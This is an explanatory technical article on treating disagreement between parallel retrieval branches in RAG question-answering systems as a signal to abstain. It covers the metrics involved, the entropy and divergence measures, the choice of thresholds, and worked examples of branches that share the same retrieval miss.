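# Disagreement between retrieval branches as a signal for when a question-answering system should abstain

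## Question answering with several retrieval branches and the option not to answer

Many current question-answering systems search a collection of documents and pass what they find to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, which writes the answer. Such a system can attempt the same question several times in parallel, with a different search or line of reasoning each time, and compare the results. If the question has one right answer and the attempts disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the system can treat the disagreement as a warning and decline to answer.

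A *branch* is one of several attempts to answer the same question. *Inter-branch disagreement* is a number that measures how much the branches' answers, or the passages they retrieved, differ on that question. Researchers have no settled name for this idea. They write about consistency, agreement, conflict or dispersion, and studies differ in what they vary between branches.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

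A language model's training data doesn't include a client's files or yesterday's news, so the model may make up an answer when asked about them. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) addresses this by adding passages from a document collection to the model's prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes the usual sequence. Before any question arrives, the system splits the documents into passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a search query, sometimes after rewording it. A component called the retriever scores the passages against the query and returns the best matches. The system adds these to the prompt, and the model answers from the question and the passages.

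Keyword search, for which BM25 is the standard formula, ranks passages higher when they contain the query's words. It handles names, codes and other rare terms well but misses passages that make the same point in different words. Dense search uses a neural network to turn the query and every passage into vectors, or lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It finds paraphrases but is less reliable on rare terms. Many systems run both and merge the rankings because the two methods "fail in different places", as Tang and colleagues put it.

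Graph search uses a different kind of index, a network of people, places and other entities and the relations between them. It starts from the entities in the question and follows their links. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) found that ordinary passage search did well on simple factual questions, recovering 83.2% of the needed evidence on one dataset, while graph search was better at connecting facts from distant parts of a text.

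Any of these methods can return passages that lack the evidence needed to answer the question (a *retrieval miss*). *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata, 2025) regards a refusal as an adequate response in that case. But models do not reliably refuse, and the same paper notes that larger models tend to answer confidently and wrongly when asked about something that does not exist.

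### What differs between branches, and why systems run them

The simplest way to make branches is to run the same prompt several times. A language model picks each next word partly at random, so repeated runs can reason differently and reach different answers. The searches can vary too. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026) start from a system that alternates between reasoning and searching, and change one step at a time, in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*. They may reword a search query, instruct the model to treat what it has found so far as unhelpful and search again, or have it check its final answer against the documents. The altered step changes what the retriever returns, which changes what the model reads next, and so on to the end of the run.

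Branches can also use different retrievers or search different collections, such as a news archive and an encyclopedia. A *closed-book branch* uses no documents, so the model answers from what it learned in training. Systems can also compare what the branches retrieve instead of their answers. In *Towards Agents That Know When They Don't Know* (2025), the system selects tables from a large database several times for the same task. If the runs select different tables, it treats the evidence as unstable and abstains.

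What varies between runs limits what their disagreement can reveal. Ten runs over the same five passages may show that a model reads them inconsistently, but they provide much less evidence about whether those were the right passages.

Most systems that run several retrieval branches do so for reasons other than measuring uncertainty, such as finding more evidence, since a single search cannot recover from a badly chosen query. *GRASP* (2026) combines a graph branch with a text branch over collections that mix documents and linked records. It reports how often the top-ranked result was correct. Before a final reranking step, the graph branch led by 27.2 percentage points on one collection and the text branch by 17.5 points on another. On a third, with reranking, the combination beat the better single branch by 10.8 points, which suggests that the two branches were finding different correct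 items. A gap as wide as 27 points is a problem for using disagreement as a signal, because a much weaker branch will often contradict a correct result.

The other common reason to use several branches is to vote. The system collects the branches' answers and returns the most frequent one. The vote count also shows how much the branches disagree. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses it in a rule that makes the system abstain if the largest group of matching answers is too small a share of the total. This signal requires almost no extra computation if the system already votes. A system that would otherwise answer once has to run additional branches, which can take substantial computation. For example, the comparison methods in Soudani and colleagues' experiments drew ten responses per question.

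A system can also respond to disagreement by searching for documents instead of abstaining. Tang and colleagues describe Rowen, a method that asks the same question in paraphrase, in other languages and of other models, and searches for documents only when the answers diverge.

### Abstention and its measures

The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query. This includes refusals of harmful requests and partial abstentions, such as a reply that disclaims knowledge and then offers a guess. Disagreement between retrieval branches is relevant only to whether the answer is likely to be wrong, and a system that uses it usually either answers or abstains completely.

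The model can decide to abstain itself, by writing that the information is missing. How often it does so correctly depends a good deal on how the system retrieves information. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for abstention in RAG, tested 40 configurations and found that the mean rate of correct abstention was 17.1% without retrieval, 56.4% with a single search, and 46.4% with repeated searches.

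A rule outside the model can instead decide when to abstain, by computing an uncertainty score for each answer and withholding the answer if the score passes a threshold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compared such rules with TruthRL, a method that trains a model to abstain, and made both decline the same share of questions. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the untrained starting model would have got 84.3% wrong, on average over nine pairings of model and dataset. For a rule based on the model's word probabilities, the figure was 59.5%. For one based on semantic entropy, which measures how far repeated answers differ in meaning, it was 84.6%. TruthRL still made fewer errors overall, because its training had also improved its answers. But disagreement among repeated answers was as good as training at picking out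 the questions to decline, and an operator can change the threshold afterwards.

Moving the abstention threshold changes two quantities. *Coverage* is the share of questions the system answers. *Selective accuracy* is the share of answered questions that it answers correctly; many papers instead report the error rate among answered questions and call it risk. Neither means much alone. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all questions, the first answers 4.95% correctly and 0.05% wrongly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% wrongly. We can't tell from these figures which model abstains better, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

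To illustrate the measures, suppose a system answers ten questions and ranks them by how much its retrieval branches disagree, from least (rank 1) to most (rank 10). Its answers are right at ranks 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and wrong at ranks 3, 7, 9 and 10. The system then keeps its answers up to a threshold rank and declines the remaining questions.

| Questions answered | Coverage | Selective accuracy | AbstainAccuracy | AbstainF1 |
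|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100% | 60% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Ranks 1–8 | 80% | 75% | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Ranks 1–6 | 60% | 83% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Ranks 1–4 | 40% | 75% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Ranks 1–2 | 20% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Selective accuracy rises from 60% to 83% as coverage falls to 60%. It then dips as coverage falls further, because the system still gives the wrong answer at rank 3 while withholding right answers ranked below it. The general trend is similar on real data. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested models on scientific claims and biomedical questions and found that error rates fell sharply as the models answered fewer of them, although it used a confidence score as the signal instead of comparing branches.

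*AUROC* measures how well the score ranks answers, without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a random wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. In the example, the wrong answer has the higher disagreement in 19 of the 24 pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, which gives an AUROC of 0.79.

The last two columns of the table give measures from Feng and colleagues that score the system's decisions at one threshold. Let A be the number of right answers the system gives and C the number of wrong ones. Let B be the number of declined questions it would have got right, and D the number it would have got wrong. *AbstainAccuracy* is (A + D) / (A + B + C + D), the share of decisions, to answer or to decline, that were correct. *AbstainF1* is the harmonic mean of a precision, D / (B + D), and a recall, D /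 (C + D). The precision falls when the system withholds right answers, and the recall falls when it gives wrong ones. When the system answers six questions, A is 5, B and C are 1 each, and D is 3.

Both scores are hard to interpret without the system's plain accuracy, because a system that is usually wrong can score high by refusing every question. In the results of Soudani and colleagues, Self-Ask, a method that breaks a question into follow-up questions, correctly answered only 10.4% of their MuSiQue questions, which require several steps of reasoning. Refusing all of them would therefore score 89.6% on AbstainAccuracy and 94.5% on AbstainF1, slightly above the 88.6% and 93.8% scored by the rule based on agreement between branches. On the easier PopQA questions, where Self-Ask got 35.6% right, the same rule reached an AbstainAccuracy of 77.2%, against 64.4% for refusing every question,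 so agreement between branches was clearly a useful signal there.

### The 2003 system and the two ways agreement misleads

Comparing parallel attempts at a question predates large language models. *In Question Answering, Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Chu-Carroll, Czuba and colleagues, 2003) described PIQUANT, an IBM system that ran several answering programs side by side. The experiments combined a program that relied mainly on hand-written rules and a text index with names, dates and places labelled in advance, and a statistical model trained on human judgments of answers. The rule-based program could search two news collections and part of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, while the statistical one searched a single collection.

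Each program gave its five best answers, and each answer's weight was the program's confidence in it. The system added up the weights of equivalent answers, so an answer that both programs found rose in the ranking. The researchers assumed that answers both programs chose with high confidence were more likely to be correct than those only one had found. On 453 questions from the 2002 round of TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems, the best combination got 44.4% right, compared with 32.9% for the better program alone on one collection. The researchers attributed about half of the improvement to the extra collections and half to the second program.

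PIQUANT gave a top answer to every question and never abstained, but one of the two scores in its evaluation came close to testing the signal. This score is the average of the share of correct answers among the most confident one, the most confident two, and so on down the list, which is the mean of selective accuracy over every level of coverage. Voting on answers raised it to 0.704, from 0.622 for the rule-based program with all its collections. The share of correct answers also rose, from 38.2% to 43.5%, so part of the gain came from better answers, and the figures do not isolate how much came from better ranking.

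Chu-Carroll and colleagues also checked which program had found passages containing the right answer. Both had for 254 of the 453 questions, only one had for 99, and neither had for the remaining 100, even though the researchers had already removed questions with no known answer in the reference collection. The statistical program had a useful passage that the rule-based one lacked for 58 questions, but adding its passages produced only 8 more correct answers. Those passages also brought in many wrong candidate answers of the right type, and because the system favoured answers that occurred often, wrong answers could "reinforce one another".

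Those counts point to two ways the disagreement signal can fail. Branches may agree on a wrong answer, as at rank 3 in the example, perhaps because every search missed the same document or because they share a misleading one. They may also disagree when a right answer is available, as at rank 8, where one branch has found the evidence and the others have not. A stricter threshold withholds more of the right answers that only some branches found, and no threshold catches a wrong answer on which all the branches agree, unless the system refuses every question. The remaining question is how often each failure happens and under what kinds of retrieval.

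## How disagreement between branches is measured and turned into a decision

Before a system can count disagreements between branches, it has to decide which answers are the same. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings but the same answer to a question about the capital of France. Matching strings, usually after converting them to lowercase and removing punctuation, works well for names, dates and yes-or-no questions. It works poorly on longer answers because, as *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) notes, a measure that compares wording gives a perfect score only when the responses use identical words.

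Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed a test for grouping answers that many later methods use. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that either can be inferred from the other. A small language model trained to recognise entailment judges this, reading each answer together with the question because "Paris" alone is not a complete statement. The procedure compares each answer in turn with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand to check the entailment model, which was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% of the time on CoQA, whose questions concern a given passage.

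### Majority share, entropy and disagreeing pairs

Suppose five branches answer A, A, A, B and C, where each letter stands for one group of equivalent answers. The *majority share* is the largest group's share of the answers, here 3/5 or 0.6. *Entropy* takes every group into account. If p is a group's share, entropy is the sum of −p ln p over the groups:

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.95

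Entropy is measured in nats here because the formula uses the natural logarithm. It is 0 when all branches agree and ln 5, or 1.61, when all five differ. *Pairwise disagreement* is the share of pairs of branches whose answers differ. Five branches form ten pairs, and only the three pairs in which both branches answer A agree, so pairwise disagreement is 7/10.

The table lists every way in which five answers can fall into groups.

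| Sizes of the groups | Majority share | Entropy (nats) | Disagreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
| 4, 1 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 4 of 10 |
| 3, 2 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 6 of 10 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 7 of 10 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.4 | 1.05 | 8 of 10 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.4 | 1.33 | 9 of 10 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 10 of 10 |

Entropy and pairwise disagreement rank these seven patterns in the same order, so with five branches they always give the same AUROC. The majority share is coarser. For example, it is the same for a 3–2 split and a 3–1–1 split.

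With more branches, the measures can rank splits differently. If six branches split 4–1–1, the majority share is 0.67 and the entropy is 0.87. If they split 3–3, the majority share is 0.50 and the entropy is 0.69. The 3–3 split is worse by majority share, the 4–1–1 split is worse by entropy, and the two are equal by pairwise disagreement, since 9 of the 15 pairs disagree in each. For abstention, majority share seems the better guide here because it is the fraction of branches that support the answer the system would give.

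Soudani and colleagues generate a main answer first, then run further branches and compute the share that match it. The main answer need not be the most common one. If it is B and five further branches return A, A, A, B and C, the score is 0.2, although the majority share among those five is 0.6. When they compared measures on repeated runs of five retrieval systems, the share matching the main answer had an average AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.68 for a plain count of answer groups and 0.58 for semantic entropy.

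They blame the weak result for semantic entropy on its reliance on the model's word probabilities. In the original version, Kuhn and colleagues add up the probabilities the model assigned to the different wordings in a group. In their example, a model assigns 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London". The entropy is 0.94 over the three wordings and 0.33 once the two Paris answers are grouped. But the probability of a whole answer shrinks as the answer gets longer, so a branch that writes full sentences can look less certain than one that gives a bare name. Using only the frequency of each group, as in the table above, avoids this problem. It also works when branches use different models or when a provider does not disclose probabilities.

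### Doubt within branches and conflict between them

The measures above take one answer from each branch. If each branch instead gives a probability for every answer, the system can separate doubt inside the branches from conflict between them. It averages the branches' distributions and computes the entropy of the average, which splits exactly into two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the branches + Jensen-Shannon divergence

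Let p₁ to pₘ be the answer distributions of m branches and p̄ their average. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of pⱼ from p̄, the sum over answers of pⱼ ln(pⱼ / p̄), measures how far branch j departs from the average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of these m values, and it equals the entropy of p̄ minus the mean entropy of the branches. This follows from writing ln(pⱼ / p̄) as ln pⱼ − ln p̄. Averaged over the branches, the ln pⱼ terms give minus the mean entropy of the branches, and the −ln p̄ terms give the entropy of p̄.

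The split matters because branches can arrive at the same average in different ways. Take two branches and two possible answers, X and Y.

| Branch 1 gives X, Y | Branch 2 gives X, Y | Entropy of the average | Average within branches | Divergence between branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

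In the top row, each branch is certain of its answer, but the two answers contradict each other. The branches may have read conflicting documents, and running either one again would not change its answer. In the bottom row, the branches agree completely, but neither can choose between X and Y, perhaps because both read passages that leave the question open. Total entropy alone would not distinguish these cases. Divergence is zero in the bottom row, so a system that used only divergence would miss the uncertainty there.

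For two branches, the divergence is at most ln 2 (about 0.693), and it stays well defined even when the branches share no answers. In *Revisiting RAG Retrievers*, Zheng, Kalaev and colleagues (2026) choose it over the Kullback-Leibler divergence partly for these properties. With m branches the maximum is ln m, so raw values from systems with different numbers of branches are not comparable.

*Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) applies the same split to language models that answer without a fixed set of branches. The part within a model is the semantic entropy of Kuhn and colleagues, and the part between models is uncertainty about which model is right. The two parts are usually called *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from the question or the data, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. These names fit retrieval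 branches only loosely, because a branch that retrieves one misleading document may have almost no entropy of its own even though it lacks the knowledge needed to answer.

A system estimates each branch's distribution by sampling several answers from it. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses components that each combine a model with a clarified version of the question. It pools the sampled answers from all components and groups them once. Grouping each component's answers separately would leave no common list of answers to average over.

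Estimating divergence from only a few samples per branch exaggerates the conflict between branches. Suppose two branches both give X and Y equal probability, so that the true divergence is 0, and the system draws one answer from each. The answers match half the time, giving an estimate of 0, and differ half the time, giving an estimate of 0.693. The average estimate is 0.347, which is entirely sampling noise. A system that runs five branches once each therefore has a usable measure of total disagreement but cannot separate conflict between branches from uncertainty within each branch.

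### Overlap between the retrieved passages

A system can compare the retrieved passages before any branch has produced an answer. The *Jaccard overlap* of two branches' passage lists is the number of passages on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two top-five lists that share one passage contain nine different passages, so their overlap is 1/9, or about 0.11.

Jaccard overlap ignores rank, although a difference at the top of a list matters more than one at the bottom. Aslam and Pavlu (2007), in *Query Hardness Estimation Using Jensen-Shannon Divergence Among Multiple Scoring Functions*, deal with this by turning each list into a probability distribution. In a list of c documents, the document at rank r receives the weight

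(1 / 2c) × (1 + 1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/c)

For a top-five list, the weights fall from 0.33 at rank one to 0.12 at rank five and add up to 1. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the weighted lists measures their disagreement. If two top-five lists share only the passage that both rank first, the divergence is 0.47. If they share only the passage that both rank last, it is 0.61, close to the 0.69 for lists that share no passages. Jaccard overlap is 0.11 in both cases where the lists share one passage.

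Aslam and Pavlu wanted to predict which queries are hard for search engines. They hypothesized that different engines return similar results for easy queries and different results for hard ones. They used ranked lists that research groups had submitted to TREC, on seven collections, and measured each query's difficulty by the average quality of its results across all the submitted systems. They then ranked the queries by how much the systems' results diverged and compared this ranking with the ranking by difficulty, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation for which 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Across the collections, τ ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 with two randomly chosen systems and from 0.41 to 0.60 with ten. Adding more systems improved it little. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.5 means that divergence puts three out of four pairs of queries in the right order of difficulty.

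Predicting how well one typical system would do was harder, with τ between 0.33 and 0.55 for ten systems. The predictions still beat the best earlier predictor on all five collections where Aslam and Pavlu could compare them. But they predicted the quality of a ranked list, and a question-answering system may need only one good passage.

Low overlap is also normal between some kinds of search. *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt a dense search method and compared it with BM25 keyword search over the same Wikipedia passages. On five sets of questions, the two methods' top twenty results had a Jaccard overlap of between 4.5% and 9.2%, or roughly two or three shared passages.

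Yet on TriviaQA, dense search returned a passage containing the right answer in its top twenty for 78.9% of questions, and keyword search did so for 76.4%. Both methods must therefore have succeeded on the same questions at least 55% of the time. Even if all the overlap between their results on that dataset fell on those questions, it would average less than 17% on them. Wikipedia often states a fact in several places, so the two methods can each find a different statement of it.

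The differences are also often useful. Ma and colleagues raised the success rate on TriviaQA to 82.6% by combining the two methods. *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (2026) tested search over documents containing text and tables. Keyword search found 64.4% of the relevant material in its top five results, dense search found 58.7%, and a combination of the two rankings found 69.5%.

A system that abstained whenever keyword and dense search returned different passages would thus decline many questions it could have answered. This means that an overlap of 5% is informative only if the same two retrievers usually overlap much more. That is consistent with Aslam and Pavlu, who used differences in divergence between queries and got their weakest results with only two systems.

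How much branches usually disagree depends on the retrievers. Zheng and colleagues compared thirteen retrievers on multi-step reasoning questions. The graph retrievers were largely redundant with one another, while BM25 contributed information that the others lacked. Seven of the graph retrievers shared a text encoder and an index, so agreement among them may partly reflect those shared components. Comparing the branches' answers instead of their retrieved passages avoids some of these problems, because two different passages can support the same answer.

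### Thresholds and trained classifiers

The simplest decision rule is a threshold on one score. Two branches either agree or disagree, so there is little choice of threshold. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) asks a model the same question twice, once directly and once broken into smaller steps. It abstains if the two final answers differ in meaning and otherwise gives the direct answer. With five branches, the majority share has only five possible values, so moving the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 may change coverage abruptly. Soudani and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9 in their abstention tests. With ten further runs, that threshold requires at least nine to match the main answer.

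The threshold for answering should depend on how much harm a wrong answer does relative to the benefit of a correct one. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) scores a correct answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and a refusal as 0, so answering has a higher expected score than refusing whenever the probability of being right is above one half. If a wrong answer instead scores −k, the expected score for answering is p − k(1 − p), where p is the probability of being right. This is positive when p is greater than k / (k + 1). For k = 9, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

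The share of branches that agree on an answer is not the probability that the answer is correct. When three of five branches agree, the answer might be right 90% of the time on easy questions and 40% of the time on hard ones. An operator therefore needs to test the system on questions with known answers to find out how often it is right at each level of agreement. Some methods also choose the threshold for abstaining to guarantee a limit on the error rate, under assumptions about future questions.

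A system can also feed several scores, including disagreement, into a classifier trained on labelled examples to predict whether an answer is correct. The threshold then applies to the classifier's output. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, show why inputs other than disagreement can help. One of their examples is the question "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", on which branches could disagree without either being wrong, because both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are acceptable answers.

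They experimented with repeated answers from single models. They trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for unambiguous ones, and weighted the two predictions by the estimated probability that the question was ambiguous. In some cases, knowing whether a question was ambiguous improved individual uncertainty measures by more than 10 points on the prediction rejection ratio. This ratio compares the benefit of withholding answers in the order given by the uncertainty score with the benefit of withholding them in a perfect order.

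For one model on AmbigQA, a dataset built around ambiguous questions, the number of answer groups and their entropy each detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance. Detection from the model's internal states reached 0.71 to 0.73. So a classifier given only disagreement scores has little basis for distinguishing a question with two good answers from one the model can't answer.

Training does not always produce a clear gain over a simple rule. *When Does Evidence-Graph Structure Predict Answer Correctness?* (2026) compared a classifier made of many small decision trees with a fixed rule that required no labelled answers. Both used properties of the retrieved evidence instead of disagreement between branches. On a summary of selective accuracy across levels of coverage, the trees scored 0.814 and the fixed rule 0.785, but with 400 questions the difference was within the range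 of chance. Logistic regression, a simpler classifier, scored 0.648. The trained trees also did less well when applied to a different retrieval set-up. An operator who changes the retriever may therefore have to collect new labels and train again, and should at least check whether the old threshold still works.

### Voting and searching again

A system that votes instead of abstaining can weight each answer by its confidence. Soudani and colleagues tested such a vote among five retrieval systems. They grouped equivalent answers, added up the confidence scores in each group, and chose the group with the highest total. A single answer with a confidence of 0.7 would therefore beat two matching answers with 0.3 each.

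This vote was right on 39.9% of questions on average across three datasets, compared with 33.0% for the best single system and 24.5% for picking one of the five answers at random. A perfect choice among the five would have reached only 47.4%, because all five systems were wrong on the other 52.6% of questions. Voting can't produce a correct answer to those questions, but abstaining would avoid a wrong one.

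If disagreement comes from missing evidence, searching again may resolve it. *AB-RAG* (2026) describes a system that begins with five passages, generates an answer and estimates its confidence from three signals. If the confidence is below a threshold, the system retrieves more passages and answers again, repeating this until the confidence is high enough or it has used up a fixed budget. If the budget runs out first, a system like this still has to decide whether to give its last answer or abstain.

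### How grouping errors change the score

All the measures based on answers depend on how the answers are grouped. In the earlier example, the branches answered A, A, A, B and C. If the entailment model wrongly puts one of the A answers in its own group, the majority share drops from 0.6 to 0.4, entropy rises from 0.95 to 1.33, and 9 pairs disagree instead of 7. A system that requires a majority share of at least 0.6 now abstains, even if A is right. If the model instead wrongly groups B with the A answers, the majority share rises to 0.8, entropy falls to 0.50 and only 4 pairs disagree. A system with a threshold of 0.8 now answers when it should have abstained.

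Requiring entailment in both directions tends to split answers into too many groups. "1912" does not entail "15 April 1912", so the two go into different groups, although a user might accept either. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives the example of two accurate descriptions of what happens when ice is heated, which the entailment test treated as different because they presented the information in a different order. Such errors are more likely with long answers, so a threshold chosen on questions with one-word answers may make the system abstain too often on questions that need a paragraph.

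That study proposes replacing the yes-or-no judgement with the average similarity between all pairs of answers, each represented as a vector. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) still groups the answers, but by the distance between their vectors. Both methods can tolerate differences in phrasing, but they may treat two answers as agreeing when only a date or a name differs, and that detail is often the part that answers the question.

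None of these methods is clearly best. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared a human rater's groupings with those of a large language model, an entailment model and a vector-based method. All three methods scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on several measures of agreement with the rater, where 1 is a perfect match, and none scored highest on every measure.

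Grouping also affects voting, because equivalent answers that are not grouped together split the vote. When Soudani and colleagues removed the grouping step from their weighted vote, the share of correct answers fell from 39.9% to 36.2%.

Merging different answers is the more dangerous error for abstention because it can completely hide disagreement between branches. In *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, Julka (2026) calls a wrong answer a *silent error* when all the sampled answers agree on it. Julka lists cleaning up answers before comparing them as one possible cause, because this can make different answers look identical.

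## Theory: why disagreement should predict error, and when the reasoning fails

Suppose two branches answer a question independently, each is right 60% of the time, and a wrong branch returns one of ten wrong answers at random. Both branches are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Both are wrong with probability 0.16, but their wrong answers match one time in ten, so they agree on a wrong answer with probability 0.016. When the branches agree, they are right 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.016) ≈ 96% of the time. When they disagree, each branch has a 38% chance of being right.

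This is the basic argument for treating disagreement as a warning: right answers coincide because there is only one, while wrong answers scatter. It works even if the branches are usually wrong. At 40% accuracy, answers on which the two branches agree are still right 82% of the time, because the right answer remains far more likely than any particular wrong one. For n branches with accuracy p and k equally likely wrong answers, the accuracy of unanimous answers is

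pⁿ / (pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ / kⁿ⁻¹)

The formula assumes that wrong answers differ. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two wrong branches always agree, and the accuracy of agreed answers in the 60% example drops from 96% to 69%. An open question has a similar problem if one wrong answer is much more likely than the rest. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, meaning that an error in one branch does not make an error in the other more likely. Finally, it assumes that the question has one right answer, unlike the earlier question about mixing up the letters of a word.

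### Chow's rule and query by committee

The theory of abstention began with work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) looked for the rule that makes the fewest errors at a given rejection rate, and returned to the problem in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Chow's rule is the threshold from the previous section, expressed in terms of losses. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and a refusal c, the system should refuse when the probability p that its most likely answer is right is below 1 − c.

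The system doesn't need to know p exactly, only whether it is above a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system answers whenever p is above 0.8, whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. A disagreement score can therefore be useful without being a probability, as long as it separates the questions above the threshold from those below it.

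*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) uses disagreement to choose what a model should learn next. The algorithm trains a committee of several models on the same labelled examples, drawing each model at random from all those that fit the examples. It then looks for an input that half the committee classifies as positive and half as negative, gets the correct label from a teacher, and trains the committee again.

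In the simplest case, the models estimate a hidden number between 0 and 1, and the teacher says whether each guess is too high or too low. Random guesses become less useful over time because most fall outside the interval that is still in doubt. With a very large committee, each guess cuts that interval in half, and the error falls exponentially with the number of guesses.

The members of this committee disagree only where the examples do not determine the answer. They all learn from the same examples, which is safe because the teacher's labels are always correct. When retrieval branches share documents, nothing guarantees that those documents are correct.

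### What agreement measures when branches share a context

The passages a model receives are its context. Julka writes the probability that a system gives answer r to question q as a sum over the contexts c that the retriever might return:

p(r | q) = Σ_c p(r | q, c) p(c | q)

Here p(c | q) is the probability that the retriever returns context c, and p(r | q, c) is the probability that the model then answers r. Repeated runs can disagree because they receive different contexts or because the model reads the same context differently. (The entropy split in the previous section separates these two causes if one counts each context as a branch.)

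If the retriever returns one context, c*, almost every time, the sum is close to p(r | q, c*). For any answer, the two differ by at most 1 − p(c* | q), which is 0.05 if c* comes up in 95% of runs. Agreement between runs then measures only how consistently the model reads c*. An operator wants consistent reading if c* contains the evidence, but consistency doesn't show whether it does.

In one of Julka's cases, the system is asked which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, a monument at Abydos. The answer is Seti I, but the retriever returns material about Ramesses II, whose temple is nearby, and all five samples answer Ramesses II. Julka calls this *retrieval-state lock-in*, a silent error that occurs when every sample receives the same wrong or empty retrieval result. The equation with a single context is a simplification, as Julka notes, because the system also breaks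 questions into parts and falls back on dense search, which keeps some variety in the contexts.

### A worked example of shared misses

Suppose retrieval finds the evidence with probability 0.7. A branch with the evidence is right 90% of the time. A branch without it gives the same tempting wrong answer 90% of the time. All other wrong answers differ from one another. The system answers only if all its branches agree.

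If three branches hit or miss the evidence independently, each is right with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and gives the tempting wrong answer with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. All three agree on the right answer with probability 0.63³ = 0.250 and on the wrong one with probability 0.27³ = 0.020. A system that answers only when all three agree therefore answers 27.0% of questions and gets 92.7% of those right.

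If the branches share one search, they hit or miss together. They agree on the right answer with probability 0.7 × 0.9³ = 0.510 and on the wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.9³ = 0.219. The system now answers 72.9% of questions but gets only 70% of those right.

| Branches | Coverage, independent searches | Selective accuracy, independent searches | Coverage, shared search | Selective accuracy, shared search |
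|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.0% | 84.5% | 81.0% | 70% |
| 3 | 27.0% | 92.7% | 72.9% | 70% |
| 5 | 10.1% | 98.6% | 59.0% | 70% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 99.98% | 34.9% | 70% |

When the branches share a search, a single branch is right 63% of the time. Requiring two branches to agree raises accuracy to 70% by removing the scattered errors. Adding more branches reduces coverage without raising accuracy any further.

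Accuracy stays at exactly 70% because the model in this example is as consistent without the evidence as with it. If it gave the tempting wrong answer only 50% of the time without the evidence, unanimous answers from three branches would be right 93.2% of the time even with a shared search, and adding branches would raise accuracy further. If it gave the wrong answer 95% of the time, adding branches would lower accuracy, to 66% with three branches and 58% with ten.

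Branches with different queries or retrievers probably fall between the two cases. Suppose they hit or miss together on a random half of the questions and independently on the other half. Unanimous answers from three branches are then right 76.1% of the time, much closer to the figure for a shared search. With ten branches, the accuracy of unanimous answers falls to 70.8%, because ten independent searches rarely produce ten matching answers and nearly all the unanimous answers come from the half where the branches hit or miss together.

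Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 states that if jurors vote independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) object that jurors in a trial all see the same evidence, which can mislead every one of them, for example if the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. They prove that a larger jury gets closer to the best interpretation of the evidence, but its chance of reaching the right verdict approaches only the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

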